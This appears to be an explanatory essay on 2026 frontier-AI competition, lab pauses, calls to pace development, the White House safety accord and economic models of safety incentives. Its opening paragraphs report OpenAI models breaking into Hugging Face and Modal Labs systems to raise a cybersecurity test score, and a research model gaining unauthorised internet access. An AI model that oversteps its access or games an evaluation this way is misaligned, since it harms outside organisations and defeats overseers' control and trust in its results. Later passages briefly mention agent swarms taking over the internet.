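OpenAI had made no such promise, but it was the company that paused. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of two other AI companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

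The longest complete stop began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. When work resumed, frontier training no longer had live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

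These pauses were real restraint on speed, but they were short. In the same calibrated race, falling 11 days behind would lower a lab's chance of beating two equal rivals from 33.3% to about 32.7%. OpenAI was also repairing its own security, and another breach could have driven away customers and led regulators to act against it. So the pauses show that a leading lab can stop for a week or two without disaster, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a six-month delay.

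OpenAI's delay of its stock-market listing is similarly hard to interpret. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Going public can add pressure for quick profits, so waiting could help. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was not giving up much capital. That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

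### The call to pace the frontier

By the summer, many people at the labs wanted someone to slow every lab at once. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In early September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

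The statement called only for the ability to slow down, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing down now so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded with surprising warmth to his call for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea.

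These replies expressed agreement, but neither they nor Amodei's essay committed a company to a slower pace. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Evaluators with an employee's access could notice the kind of hidden progress that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But this would help rivals trust one another only if the evaluators could tell outsiders about it.

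In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people. The first three principles would make labs show what they are doing, and only the last two would limit their speed.

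### The White House accord

Between Amodei's two essays, the government organised an agreement that dealt only with safety controls. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. As Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, explains, it asks each company for four things:

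- internal controls that track what its models can do in areas such as biology, check that they behave as intended and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an outside auditor to verify that they work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force and sets no penalties, though it mentions that turning the steps into law may make sense later. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the measures. On 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

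All six companies signed the accord, so customers can't tell from a signature which of them is the most careful. They could tell from published audits, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish any.

The accord also leaves every company free to go as fast as it likes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that if audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs free to race would respond to the lower risk by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%.

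An agreement to limit speed might also be illegal. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance tends to be more lenient toward agreements on standards than toward those on prices or output. A joint limit on research speed could fall between the two.

### How a careful lab could start a race to the top

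Anthropic has long claimed that a careful company can improve the whole industry by example. Amodei says it wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and he calls the result a race to the top.

Rivals may copy a lab's safety measure even if they don't have good intentions. Suppose the measure costs $10 million a year, and any lab without it loses $15 million in sales once a rival has it. When the first lab adopts the measure, each of the others saves $5 million by copying it. The first lab also shows that the measure is practical, which makes it harder for others to tell legislators that it can't be done. Once the law requires it, even a lab that doesn't mind losing customers has to comply.

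The careful lab has to be at the frontier to have this influence. Rivals have no reason to copy a company whose customers they don't want, and a small lab can't show that its methods work on the most capable models. This is the main argument for racing in order to make the race safer.

The spread of safety policies fits the argument well. One company's voluntary policy became common practice within two years and a legal requirement in California soon after. OpenAI matched the promise to give evaluators access within a day. Both measures are fairly cheap. If the measure in the example cost $50 million instead of $10 million, the other labs would rather lose $15 million in sales than adopt it. That may be why rivals copied Anthropic's policy but didn't give up military contracts or advertising revenue, and why Anthropic withdrew the most expensive part of the policy, the promise to pause.

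### When customers pay for safety

Customers may push suppliers toward safety even if no lab sets an example. Tsoy's model can be used to calculate how strong this pressure is. In it, the businesses that bear the cost of an AI model's accidents can reduce that cost by paying for extra safety training. The supplier can also train the AI model, and it charges higher fees when the AI model saves customers money.

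Suppose a business's yearly accident losses equal $100 million divided by the number of units of safety training behind its product, and each unit costs $1 million. If the business has to do all the training itself, it pays for ten units, because $10 million of training plus $10 million of accidents is the lowest total. If fines made accidents four times as expensive, it would pay for 20.

The supplier's training fits each customer's work less well but helps all of them at once. Suppose that n units of it are worth √n to every customer, and that the supplier can collect half of what they save through flat subscription fees. Its best choice then depends on how many customers it has:

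| Customers | Supplier spends | Worth to each customer | Each customer adds | Total safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6 million | 2.5 units | 7.5 units | 10 units |
| 40 | $100 million | 10 units | 0 units | 10 units |
| 100 | $184 million | 13.6 units | 0 units | 13.6 units |

With up to 40 customers, the supplier's spending doesn't make any product safer, because customers cut their own training by the same amount. With more than 40, the supplier does more training than the customers would have done themselves, but it still stops too early. With 100 customers, it would raise the total to 17 units if it could collect everything they save.

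If the customers used an open-weight model without further safety training, each would go back to buying ten units. A supplier with many customers therefore makes them safer than they would be alone. The supplier also spends more on safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token. Moving liability for accidents from customers to the supplier changes nothing, because the supplier raises its fees to cover it.

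Tsoy finds that as long as switching suppliers has some cost, competition lowers suppliers' fees but doesn't change their safety spending. Competition therefore does less for safety than the phrase "race to the top" suggests. Customers in this model pay for safety because accidents hurt them, and they don't care whether the supplier has good intentions.

Customer demand supports some kinds of safety work more than others. A bank will pay for a chatbot that gives customers correct advice, because wrong advice leads to complaints and fines. It has little reason to pay for research into whether next year's model might escape its developer's control, because its own spending would barely change that risk and everyone would share the benefit.

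### The critics of the careful lab

Some critics think that a company as successful as Anthropic shouldn't be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial incentives can make the dangers of AI worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company had had two profitable quarters, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

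Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh cite others who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

These critics are right that a common slowdown would benefit the leading lab. If every lab takes six months longer, the leader keeps its lead and the race becomes safer. Amodei's support for such a rule is therefore poor evidence that he would sacrifice profit for safety. But the rule could still be good for everyone else, so his motives don't determine whether governments should adopt it.

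A more damaging criticism is that racing to stay at the frontier eventually changes a company. *Two Anthropics* accepts that being at the frontier has benefited Anthropic, whose valuation reached $380 billion by February 2026. But it argues that the hope of raising rivals' standards is "colliding with what the company has actually become". The more investors pay for growth, the more they would lose if Anthropic paused and its rivals did not. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

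In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's abandoned promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). By 24 November, the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures.

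People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement's main charge is still hard to dismiss, because Amodei accepts much of it. He wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" but that the risks now required more. Anthropic argues in its defence that its rivals would build the same systems less carefully if it stopped. That may be true, but Anthropic and its rivals could each make that argument at any level of danger.
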